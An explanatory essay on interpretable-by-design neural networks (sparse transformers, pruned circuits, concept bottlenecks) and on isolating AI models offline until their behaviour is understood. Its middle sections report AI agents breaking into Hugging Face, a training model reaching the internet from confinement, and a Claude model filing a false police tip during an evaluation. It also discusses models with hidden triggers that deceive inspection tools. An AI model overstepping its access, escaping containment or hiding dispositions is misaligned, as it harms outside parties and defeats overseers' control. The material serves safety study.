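# Building AI from understood neural components and keeping it offline until its behaviour is known

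## The two proposals and the terms they use

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line. They choose the general shape of an artificial neural network, run a very large amount of data through it, and let an automatic procedure adjust billions of numbers until the outputs are good. The system may work very well, but its developers cannot tell from those numbers what it will do in a situation they have not tried.

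Two proposals respond to this, and people often make them together. One is to build AI on a neural architecture whose parts people understand before they use the system. The other is to keep the system off the internet until they know how it behaves. A developer could adopt either without the other, by connecting a well-understood network to the internet on its first day or by keeping a poorly understood one offline. OpenAI's recent plan is close to the second case. In October 2026 it announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. As far as outsiders know, those models are no easier to understand than earlier ones.

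### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of neurons, which are small units of arithmetic. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and f is often the rule "keep the sum if it is positive, otherwise give zero". The output, a, is the neuron's activation. With this rule, a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and no constant gives 1 for the inputs 4 and 1, and 0 for the inputs 1 and 4. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input. Anyone who has the network's file can therefore inspect the weights without running the network, but the activations exist only while it runs.

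Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on what earlier layers produced. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the layers share a running list of numbers for each piece of text, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back in. If x is the list before a layer and F is the function the layer computes, the list afterwards is x + F(x). A layer near the end can therefore use what a layer near the start added. Transformers are hard to analyse partly because all the layers add to the same list.

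A component is any part of a network that someone can examine on its own, such as a weight, a neuron, an attention channel (which carries information from one place in the text to another) or a larger module. Most components have more than one job. A network internally represents features, which are properties of the input such as "inside a quotation", and it can store more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

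For example, two neurons can represent three features if each feature is a pattern of activation over the pair: (1, 0) for the first, (−0.5, 0.87) for the second and (−0.5, −0.87) for the third. (These neurons can output negative numbers.) The pattern identifies the feature as long as only one is present at a time. But neither neuron stands for a single feature, because each takes part in more than one, and this makes the network hard for a person to interpret neuron by neuron. Features can also interfere with each other. If the second and third are present together, their patterns add to (−1, 0), which looks like the negative of the first. Networks can work despite such interference because most features are absent from most inputs.

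A circuit is a group of components that, together with their connections, carries out one task. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching a component off, or fixing it at a constant value, and seeing what stops working. If the network can still do the task when everything outside the proposed circuit is off, but fails when the circuit itself is off, that is decent evidence that they have found the right parts.

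### Explaining a network afterwards, or building one to be read

People can make a neural network understandable by designing it to be interpretable or by explaining it after training. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether the readable parts belong to the model's own computation. A design is intrinsically interpretable, or interpretable by design, if the model uses its readable parts to produce its output, so that changing one of them directly changes the output. Explanation after training applies outside tools to a model that is already fixed. Some of these tools make small changes to the input and observe the output. Others train a second, simpler model to imitate or decompose the first model's activations.

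The second-model approach can produce unfaithful explanations. An explanation is faithful when it describes the computation the model performs, but a second model can give the same answers as the first for different reasons. Gao and colleagues call this a "fidelity gap". They accept that intervening directly on a network's components is more faithful, but only locally, because it yields many small, reliable facts that are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

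Models designed to be readable used to be weak. The classic example is the additive model, whose prediction is a sum of separate functions, one for each input: F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … Plotting each function shows exactly what, say, a patient's age contributes to a risk score. But such a model cannot represent how one word changes the meaning of another, and language consists largely of these interactions. Gao and colleagues think newer designs have loosened the trade-off between readability and power, and they sort them into five families: models with transparent mathematical operations, models that route predictions through named concepts, models that keep different kinds of information in separate spaces, models made of distinct modules, and models trained so that only a few pathways are active at once. They identify drawbacks for each family, usually some loss of expressive power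 or harder training. The line between interpretable design and explanation after training is also less clear than the definition implies. Some hybrid designs keep a readable route but add an unreadable side channel to recover performance, and Gao and colleagues still classify these as interpretable by design.

### Four versions of readable AI

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in 2019. She objected to using black-box models for high-stakes decisions, such as those in criminal justice, and adding a second model to explain the first. She argued that the explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original model, the original would be unnecessary. She proposed building small models instead, such as a short list of rules or a point score that a judge could add up on paper. Gao and colleagues cite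 her for the claim that a model can be interpretable and still perform well, and all later work in this line depends on that claim.

Daniel Filan wanted the same property in far larger systems. CHAI's *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018), a notice from the Berkeley research centre where he worked, dates his first post on the idea to June 2018. Two years later, he made it part of a wider plan in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*. Mechanistic transparency means understanding how a system works inside well enough to cover inputs nobody has tried. Explaining why it gave one particular answer is not enough. Filan said he had no blueprint for a safe AI. He would take networks much like present ones and add a regulariser, a pressure during training that rewards readable structure with little or no loss of performance. Developers would then inspect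 the result before deployment and decline to release anything that looked able and inclined to cause human extinction. He calls this a "filter" and wants it to work "zero-shot", meaning before the system has had any chance to do damage.

Filan's conditions include that the inspection tools should not themselves be machine-learning systems, unless someone has already made those systems transparent and checked them. Developers also need to define what they are looking for in terms of facts available before the system runs. Defining an agent as "whatever behaves as if it had goals" fails this condition, because developers would have to run the system to find out whether it was an agent. Filan concedes that nobody has a satisfactory computational definition of "belief" or "optimisation", and that it may be impossible to extract the needed facts from a typical network in a reasonable time.

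The first long comment under *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* questioned evidence Filan had cited, from work that trains networks so that small decision trees can represent them. The commenter looked up the hardest task in that work, picking out certain consonants in recorded speech, and found that the ordinary network scored about 0.95 and the tree about 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The commenter also thought Rudin's case held for simple tasks with few inputs but did not carry over to image or speech recognition, let alone to anything more general. Filan answered this wider objection by saying that few people had tried, so nobody knew how hard it was. That was a fair answer in 2020, but considerably more people have tried since.

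*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the London company Conjecture, instead proposed "to build predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. Conjecture wanted a machine whose limits people could state in advance, and did not undertake to give it good goals. The company withheld most technical details because, it said, other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. It later sketched a design that uses as much ordinary code as possible, calls on existing large language models for bounded jobs, and follows steps of reasoning a human would take. Other designs similarly keep a system's memory in readable text or write its logic as ordinary code.

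Chris Leong's *A Naive Proposal for Constructing Interpretable AI* is the most concrete of the four and, by his own account, extremely speculative. It builds on OpenAI's finding that a language model can write a short label for a neuron in another network, and that a language model can then predict from the label alone how strongly the neuron should respond to a given text. Leong calls the predicted version a simulated neuron. He would label every neuron in the first layer, then reverse the process by training each one to behave as its label predicts, so that the label describes it much better. He would then freeze that layer, train the rest of the network on its original task, and repeat these steps for each remaining layer.

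Leong expects this to hurt performance and require a great deal of computation. To recover some of the performance, he would add a few neurons that don't have to match a label, which would be messy but confined to a known part of the network. He also hopes that giving neurons assigned jobs would leave little room for hidden jobs, such as helping to deceive the developers. The best objection, made in a reply to his post, is that a label can correlate well with a neuron's activity without explaining what the neuron does mechanistically. Someone could complete Leong's method, with every part labelled, and still have most of the work of explaining how the parts combine left to do.

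The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* separates three routes to transparency: building more transparent agents from black-box parts, developing tools that make the parts themselves less opaque, and creating a new kind of AI. Conjecture's plan is closest to the first route. Filan's and Leong's belong to the second, though Leong would have developers decide in advance that a model's internals must be legible and force them to be. Only Rudin proposes doing without large neural networks, and she was writing about decisions that don't require them.

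### Where in a model's life a connection matters

"Keep it offline" sounds like a single instruction, but a large model goes through several stages, and it does different things at each.

| Stage | What happens | Where a live connection matters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge stored collection | Developers need the internet to gather the text. The model does not |
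| Reinforcement learning with tools | The model attempts tasks such as coding, searching or operating an application, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward | The model now acts, so its errors can reach other people's systems |
| Evaluation | Staff and outside testers measure what the model can do and how it behaves | Some tests use live websites, or need contact with outside services |
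| Internal use | Employees give the model real work | The model can reach whatever the employee's tools can reach |
| Release | Customers use it | Much of the product's value depends on the connection |

OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 show which stages its staff worried about. In July, agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wrote in August that it had immediately paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It restored a restricted way to execute code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. The pause depended on what a model could do while running, and a model predicting stored text has no tools or access to other systems.

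Evaluating an AI model can be unsafe if the test uses a live website, because the model's actions there are real. Anthropic discovered this when it reviewed its own records, as The Tribune reported in *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. In one run, a Claude model submitted a police tip form containing invented information. The form went to spam and nobody acted on it. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found so far to be minimal, but in October 2026 it restricted live access across its internal evaluations.

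The word "deployment" is also ambiguous. A commenter on Filan's post raised the case of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained mostly in simulation, played increasingly strong human players along the way, and finally played anyone who logged on. It is unclear which of these stages counts as deployment. A regulator could reasonably choose the public launch, but someone who wants the inspection finished before the system interacts with the outside world may need it done before the first match against a human.

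### Four kinds of isolation

Isolation is any arrangement that limits which outside systems an AI can reach. These arrangements vary considerably in strength.

An air gap is the strictest form of isolation. The computers have no network connection to the outside, and people must carry anything that goes in or out by hand. This is a heavy demand for a laboratory that trains models in remote data centres. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that research teams would in effect have to move into the data centres, "in Iowa or somewhere around the world", and he doubted that the gain in security justified the overhead for a company acting alone. UNN carried his remarks in *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*.

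A filtered network stays connected but lets only approved traffic through, so its protection depends on what is approved. ChatGPT's environment for running code is an everyday example. In *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, Willison (2026) reported experiments in which ordinary internet requests from user code all failed, while the standard installers could still fetch software packages through a curated internal relay. A separate tool could download from selected public addresses.

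A sandbox limits what a program can do on the machine where it runs. A model inside one may write files, run code and use tools, but the sandbox is meant to keep it from reaching the rest of the computer. A sandbox may have a full internet connection, a filtered one or none, so a model running "in a sandbox" is not necessarily offline.

A stored copy of the web is more a substitute for the internet than a barrier against it. OpenAI saved and indexed a large amount of web content, which it calls an "offline world", for its models to search and browse in training. It also offers customers an offline web search in ChatGPT. It warns them that the model can open a particular page only if the page is in the store, and that the search suits stable research better than anything that depends on today's news. Nobody receives what a model enters on a stored page, so the model can fill in a saved form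 without troubling anyone, but testing on such pages teaches its developers little about what happens when a person or another program responds.

In practice developers combine these measures. OpenAI uses sandboxes, restricted communication between agents and the stored web copy, but this still falls short of an air gap. The company says complete isolation is not feasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections, as TechCentral.ie reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. So "offline" in current usage means that the model has no live internet access, even if the machines still have outside connections.

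The idea of isolating an untrusted system predates modern AI. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson named the "confinement problem", which is how to run an untrusted program and be sure that it passes nothing on to outsiders. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, applied the question to superhuman machines in 1993. He thought that a mind much faster than its keepers would eventually give them helpful advice that had the effect of setting it free. The philosopher David Chalmers added in 2010 that a perfectly leakproof system would be pointless, since nobody could observe it. These writers were considering finished systems, whereas developers now isolate AI that is still being trained, in many runs at once, inside environments that thousands of researchers are constantly creating, changing and testing, according to an OpenAI security engineer quoted by UNN.

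### The joint argument

When people put the two proposals together, the reasoning comes to something like this:

1. Developers can build useful networks out of readable parts.
2. If people can read the parts, they can predict the whole.
3. Isolation prevents serious harm in the meantime.
4. There is a recognisable point at which people know how the system behaves.

All four have to hold. If useful networks cannot have readable parts, the plan will produce a safe system that nobody wants, and developers will keep using unreadable ones. Understanding the whole network from its parts is a separate step that is easy to overlook. Filan asked for a theory of agents alongside his tools because a developer might see every mechanism in a network and still not know which combinations are dangerous.

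The claim about isolation requires only that nothing seriously harmful happen, so an escape that did no damage would not refute it. According to TechCentral.ie, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet from inside its restricted environment on September 20, 2026, and the company suspended its main training work for almost two weeks. This is evidence against assuming that barriers will hold. How strongly it counts against the third premise depends on what a more capable model would have done with the same opportunity.

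The last premise gets the least attention. OpenAI intends to stay offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget noted that it has not described what those improvements would look like. Anthropic's restriction is to last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Both conditions depend largely on whether the equipment around the model lets staff see what it is doing and stop it. Both companies have adopted the isolation half of the joint proposal, but neither has promised to keep its model offline until it understands the model's parts.

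The original ending rests on a good argument that watching an isolated system can never be enough. Filan's example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knew when he wrote, so no simulated world could contain them. A system that behaves well until it sees those factors, and badly afterwards, would pass every offline test. The example is deliberately contrived, but ordinary differences between a test environment and the world could also trigger bad behaviour. Finding such a disposition in advance requires examining the system's internals. A record of good behaviour in isolation, however long, therefore gives no reason by itself to end the isolation.

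Inspection also needs isolation. Reading a network takes time, and much of the work involves running it, since ablation means switching parts off and watching the result. The system has to stay isolated during that work. Chris Olah, who has led much of the research on circuits, valued interpretability for giving developers a "mulligan", a golfer's second chance at a shot. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes developers examining a model before deployment and, if it has learned the wrong thing, throwing it away and training another. This works only if the first model has not already done something irreversible in the world. Olah's point also depends on the model not actively working to deceive the tools.

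*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* argues that the combination defeats itself. A cognitive emulation system would apparently have to stay locked away to be deemed safe, and outsiders would then have to take its safety properties at face value, much as they do with black-box models today. News that the architecture worked would also give rivals a reason to copy it, and they might not take the same precautions.

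## Networks in which each neuron has few connections

Filan wanted training itself to push a network towards readable structure. A team at OpenAI later tried a very direct way of doing this, which was to force almost all of a transformer's weights to be zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe the method and its results. (Leo Gao, who led the project, is a different Gao from the one who led the survey of interpretable designs.)

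A weight of zero is the same as a missing connection. In an ordinary, dense model, almost all weights are nonzero and each neuron connects to thousands of others. In the sparse models, each neuron has only a few dozen connections, according to OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). The team expected this to discourage superposition. Spreading one concept over many neurons takes many connections, so a network with few of them is more likely to represent each concept in one place.

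### How the training works

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in Python code. At each training step, an optimiser makes a small change to every weight to improve the predictions, as in ordinary training. Then, within each weight matrix (the table of weights that links one set of components to another), the procedure keeps the weights furthest from zero, up to a limit, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix held the six weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3, −1.2, 0.02 and 0.4, and the limit were three, the procedure would keep 0.9, −1.2 and 0.4.

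A model starts out fully dense, and the permitted share of nonzero weights falls steadily over roughly the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again, because the optimiser still calculates a change for it and may make it large enough to be kept. Training therefore determines which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

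The team also let only the largest quarter of the activations through at each point where components read or write. The procedure avoids leaving any neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights, since neurons with too few tend to stop responding to anything. The model also has one dense table listing how likely each token is to follow the current one, so the scarce connections don't have to store common pairs. The table has many entries, but their meaning is obvious.

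Gao and colleagues found that, among models with the same total number of weights, sparser ones had simpler circuits but higher pretraining loss, meaning they predicted their training text less well. When the team made a model wider and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, its circuits became simpler and its loss fell. A wider model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer.

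### Pruning a model down to one task

To measure how simple the circuits were, the team wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one task, it chooses whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it chooses whether ".add" or "+=" should follow a variable's name, which depends on whether the variable holds a set or a string. The team then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do each task.

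They built these circuits from very small pieces, called nodes. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight joining two nodes. The search gives every node a switch, m, which is 1 if the node stays in the circuit and 0 if it goes, and replaces the node's activation x with

m·x + (1 − m)·x̄

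where x̄ is the node's average activation over the training text. A deleted node therefore outputs a constant and carries no information about the current input. A second round of training, with the model's own weights fixed, sets the switches to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

where λ is the penalty for each node. A switch that jumps between 0 and 1 gives a training procedure no slope to follow. Each switch therefore has an underlying number that can move gradually, and the procedure uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve in place of the jump. One setting of the switches has to work for every prompt in the task and every position in the text. The target was usually a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86% (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86).

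Averaged over the tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same pretraining loss. In ablation tests, the circuits were sufficient for the tasks when all other nodes were fixed at their average values. They were also necessary, because fixing only the circuits' nodes badly damaged performance.

### Closing a string

The simplest circuit they explained determines which quotation mark should end a string. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full.

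The earliest layer contains a quote detector neuron, which is positive on any opening quotation mark, and a quote classifier neuron, which is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head carries this information to the end of the string. An attention head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" and a "value" at each position in the text so far, then takes a weighted average of the values, with the most weight where query times key is largest. In this circuit, the detector supplies the key, the classifier supplies the value, and the query stays about the same whatever the text is.

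Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the text so far has ten tokens, and query times key comes to 5 at the opening mark and 0 at the other nine. The weight on the opening mark is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9) ≈ 148 / 157 ≈ 0.94

If the value there is +1 and the other values are 0, the head outputs about +0.94, and the model predicts a double mark. If the value is −1, the head outputs about −0.94, and the model predicts a single mark.

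The team checked parts of this account on ordinary training text as well as on the task. Holding the query constant everywhere raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as removing the query did, so treating it as a constant is a reasonable simplification. The circuit's two central neurons and two central attention channels have only 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could work out the circuit without knowing the task. Across all the training text, one node is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They say they chose that node because it was unusually clean.

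### Counting brackets

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. Some channels detect opening brackets. An attention head with a query close to zero gives every position the same weight, so it averages the output of these channels over the text so far. The network uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. A later attention head applies a threshold to the average, and the model closes two brackets if the average is above it.

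An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. With b opening brackets in n tokens, the signal is proportional to b/n. In a text of ten tokens, a flat list gives 1/10 = 0.1 and a nested list gives 2/10 = 0.2, and a threshold of 0.15 would tell them apart. But a nested list in a text of 40 tokens gives only 2/40 = 0.05, which falls below the threshold, so the model should wrongly close one bracket. (These numbers are again only an illustration.)

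Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict this failure on long lists, then found it when they tested the full, unpruned model. They call it "context dilution". They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, which raised the average. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, although nobody had analysed their circuits.

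The joint argument relies on results like this. Someone who had read the circuit could have warned of the error before any user encountered it, which is what Filan wanted from inspection. The prediction was also about the whole model, so it did not depend on the pruned version being an accurate copy.

But the researchers needed more manual work to read this circuit than the string circuit. They removed some redundant parts and rescaled others to compensate. The six channels in their simplified account have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components they left out have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without starting from the task. They describe a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, only roughly. Each of the three took about a day of a researcher's time, and the team had picked them because they looked simple.

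### When a pruned circuit misdescribes the model

A small circuit that does a task may not be the one the full model uses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and say their circuits do not meet causal scrubbing, a stricter standard than fixing a node at its average. In causal scrubbing, if an explanation treats two activations as meaning the same thing, swapping them should make no difference. If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing the node's activation with one from any other input should also make no difference.

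In February 2026 a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme published a replication that found the problem in practice. It compared sparse and dense models, trained on simple English stories, on three English tasks. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the tasks, but on the third, telling questions from statements, only some of them did, and by a smaller margin.

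The researcher then pruned a model for a nonsense version of the pronoun task. The original task was to follow a name with the right pronoun, as in "when Rita went out, she". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but 30 is still very few for a rule the model had never learned. This suggests that pruning can create a circuit as well as find an existing one.

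Pruning the rest of the network also changed what some nodes represented. One was positive on men's names in the full model but negative on women's names in the pruned one. Another responded to whether a sentence was a question, but only after pruning. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head focused on the name in the full model but spread its attention evenly over the whole text after pruning. The circuit still gave the right answer because the remaining value channels were nearly inactive except on names. Someone who studied only the pruned circuit would miss how the full model located the name.

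The most worrying result for safety came from a test on sentences that mention two people and end with a pronoun, "him" or "her", referring to the first. During pruning the two people were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could answer correctly either by using the first person's sex or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The second method fails when both people are of the same sex. The full model was right on 81% of same-sex sentences, so it cannot have relied on that shortcut. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 produced circuits that used only the shortcut and gave almost no probability to the right answer on same-sex sentences. Someone who trusted such a circuit would have wrongly predicted that the full model would usually fail on those sentences.

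A commenter who works on a related method suggested that when a search can switch off any of a very large number of nodes, it can pick a set where the effects of removing them happen to cancel out in the right way. The replication also found that pruning shrinks activations, and that a standard rescaling step near the end of the network then magnifies whatever is left. This can make a computation spread across many nodes appear to depend on only a few. Holding the rescaling at its original level made the circuits much larger but did not reliably make them generalise better.

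It is unclear how much of this applies to OpenAI's own circuits, because the replication usually set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. The replication's author chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have added around 100 nodes to the circuit for the pronoun task. The author also says the results are evidence against the pruning method and reveal little about whether sparse training is worthwhile. That seems right, since researchers could use a better method to search for circuits in the same sparse models.

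Circuits extracted by other researchers have not always passed the necessity test. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, trained their own sparse model with the layout of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. On two of four tasks, ablating the circuits they extracted barely hurt performance or even improved it. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than for most, because its explanation predicted new mistakes in the full model.

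### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid these problems is to examine what each weight does across all the model's training text, instead of searching for circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) automated this for two sparse models and two dense ones in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*.

They set one weight to zero, ran the model, and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then looked at those places and wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess at when the weight matters. One such program might return "true" whenever the current word is "import" or "from". To test a program f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f returned "true" and measured how much of the damage this undid:

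recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀)

L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_∅ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f the loss with the weight restored only where f applies. If these losses were 2.000, 2.010 and 2.002, recovery would be 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. A program passed if recovery was at least 0.75 and if restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 0.25. The program also had to apply to no more than half of the text, which excluded programs that return "true" nearly everywhere.

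The percentages below are shares of the nonzero weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled. The stricter test required the average score over ten further samples of text to be good by a margin too large to be due to chance.

| Model | Passed on new text | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
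| Dense model from the replication (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the abstract of this work for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, reports the results of the less strict test: 17–35% for the sparse models and 5–9% for the dense ones. The stricter test widens the gap in relative terms, because most of the apparent explanations in dense models depended on which text the researchers used. Using a different language model to write the programs changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, but did not change how the four models ranked.

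Weights with a large effect were easier to explain. In the sparse models, about a quarter of these passed the stricter test. Some of the results are also more detailed than an explanation of a whole neuron would be. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate roles. Some matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers.

Most of the sampled weights still have no explanation that passes, partly because the programs could use only a few neighbouring tokens. A weight involved in closing strings scored −0.98 when a program could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could use tokens up to eight positions back. The programs also could not express more complicated conditions, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so the true share of explainable weights may be higher.

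The method also partly answers the objection that Leong's labels can match a neuron's activity without explaining it, because a description has to account for the damage that removing the weight causes. But the description still gives only the conditions under which a weight matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that it doesn't explain what the weight computes under those conditions.

### What it costs, and how far it has scaled

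Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because the hardware is built for dense networks. A modern AI chip does most of its computation in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues cite about 989 trillion operations a second for these units on Nvidia's H100 chip, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Nonzero weights scattered around a matrix do not form solid blocks, so the chip either multiplies mostly zeros or uses the slower units.

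Training is also inefficient because the optimiser works out changes for all the weights, including those at zero, and many neurons end up doing nothing. Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to help, but not enough for sparse models to catch up. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring, because any weight might have to connect to any part of the circuit. They conclude that nobody will be able to train the most capable models this way.

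Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* and a later review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), both still list this as an open challenge. Gao, posting on the AI Alignment Forum as leogao (2025), wrote that his longer-term goal was a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He thought this could help develop a general theory of how such systems think. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, asked in reply how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as those holding the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. Those circuits would presumably need many more than two neurons and two attention channels.

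Limiting the number of active neurons without restricting the weights may take less compute. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction. They estimate that cutting the number of active neurons per layer from 64 to 8 requires a model only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. However, each of these circuits explains only one prediction, while OpenAI's have to work for a whole task, and the model is again very small.

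### Using sparse networks to explain dense ones

If the most capable models have to be dense, sparse networks might still help to explain them. Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at every layer. If h_d is the dense model's residual stream at some layer and h_s is the sparse model's, each bridge contains an encoder f and a decoder g, trained so that

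f(h_d) ≈ h_s and g(h_s) ≈ h_d

They also trained hybrids of the two models to match the dense model's predictions. A hybrid runs one model up to a certain layer, translates the result, and finishes the computation in the other model. This training pushes the two models to do similar work at each layer, whereas models trained only to match in their final answers could compute them differently.

The team tested the bridges on a pair of four-layer models. They chose a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single quotation marks from double ones. On a double-quoted string, they set the channel's activation to the value it would have on a single-quoted string, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, shifted the dense model's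 predictions in the expected direction but less strongly. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. To save computation, they suggest training a bridged model only on text relevant to one important behaviour, such as deception, and using the findings as part of the evidence that a model is safe.

A bridged model is still a second model, so the survey's fidelity gap applies to it even if it responds correctly to a few changes. Yan and colleagues try to narrow that gap by starting from the dense model's weights. They approximate each weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. This creates units between A and B that are each connected to only a few inputs and outputs, and researchers can ablate them one at a time. They replaced all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices in GPT-2 Small, leaving about 27 million nonzero weights. After brief further training, the loss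 was 3.44. Their sparse model trained from scratch, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but used about 140 times as much text.

That is a large saving, and the method also produced circuits that passed the necessity test on all four tasks. But the rewritten network only approximates the original, and its loss was 3.90 before the further training. Some of its units interact with each other, and Yan and colleagues caution against assuming that each unit has a single meaning. They also tried the method on Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, but replaced only one matrix.

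## Models that pass every prediction through named concepts

To build a concept bottleneck model, developers first choose a list of named concepts, then train the model so that its predictions have to pass through them. With a sparse network, researchers find out what each node represents only after training.

Koh and colleagues introduced this design for classification in 2020. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe it as two steps:

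x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c)

Here φ turns the input x into a list of concept activations c, and ψ predicts the answer y from that list alone. In the original version ψ is linear, so each prediction is a weighted sum of concepts. Suppose a model for identifying birds gives "red breast" an activation of 0.9 and "long beak" an activation of 0.1. If the weights for "robin" are 3 and −2, its score is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.5, and a person can see where the score came from. (These numbers are invented.)

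Each training example needs correct concept labels as well as a correct answer. During training, a concept loss penalises activations that differ from the labels, and a prediction loss penalises wrong answers.

A fixed list of concepts loses information because nothing outside it can affect the answer. If wing colour is not on the list, the model must give the same answer for two birds that differ only in wing colour. The problem is much worse for language, because a language model has to choose exact words, and no practical list of topics determines whether a sentence needs "a" or "the".

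In 2024 Ismail and colleagues, working on generative models, added a second channel of "unknown" concepts. These have no labels, so training can use them for information the named concepts leave out. An extra loss pushes them away from the named concepts so the two channels don't store the same information. This recovers what was missing, but part of each prediction now passes through concepts that nobody has named.

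### Labelling a trillion tokens with concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, applied this design to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It had released the model's weights by March 2026 and published its full account in August. Before training, the company needed text labelled with concepts, but no existing list of concepts was broad enough, so it built Atlas, an automated system that creates the list and uses it to label text.

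Atlas cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, typically about 150 tokens long. A language model wrote short tags for each chunk. For example, it gave a passage about catching rare Pokémon the tags "gaming" and "random-generation", and described its tone as "neutral". This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

The team grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity of meaning and discarded about 17,000 whose tags did not belong together. The language model named the remaining clusters, and the team merged near-duplicates. Of the 33,732 labels in the final list, around 33,600 describe what a text is about, about 80 describe its tone, 38 refer to demographic groups and 8 concern alignment. The team then trained a smaller model to apply these labels and ran it on about 11 billion chunks.

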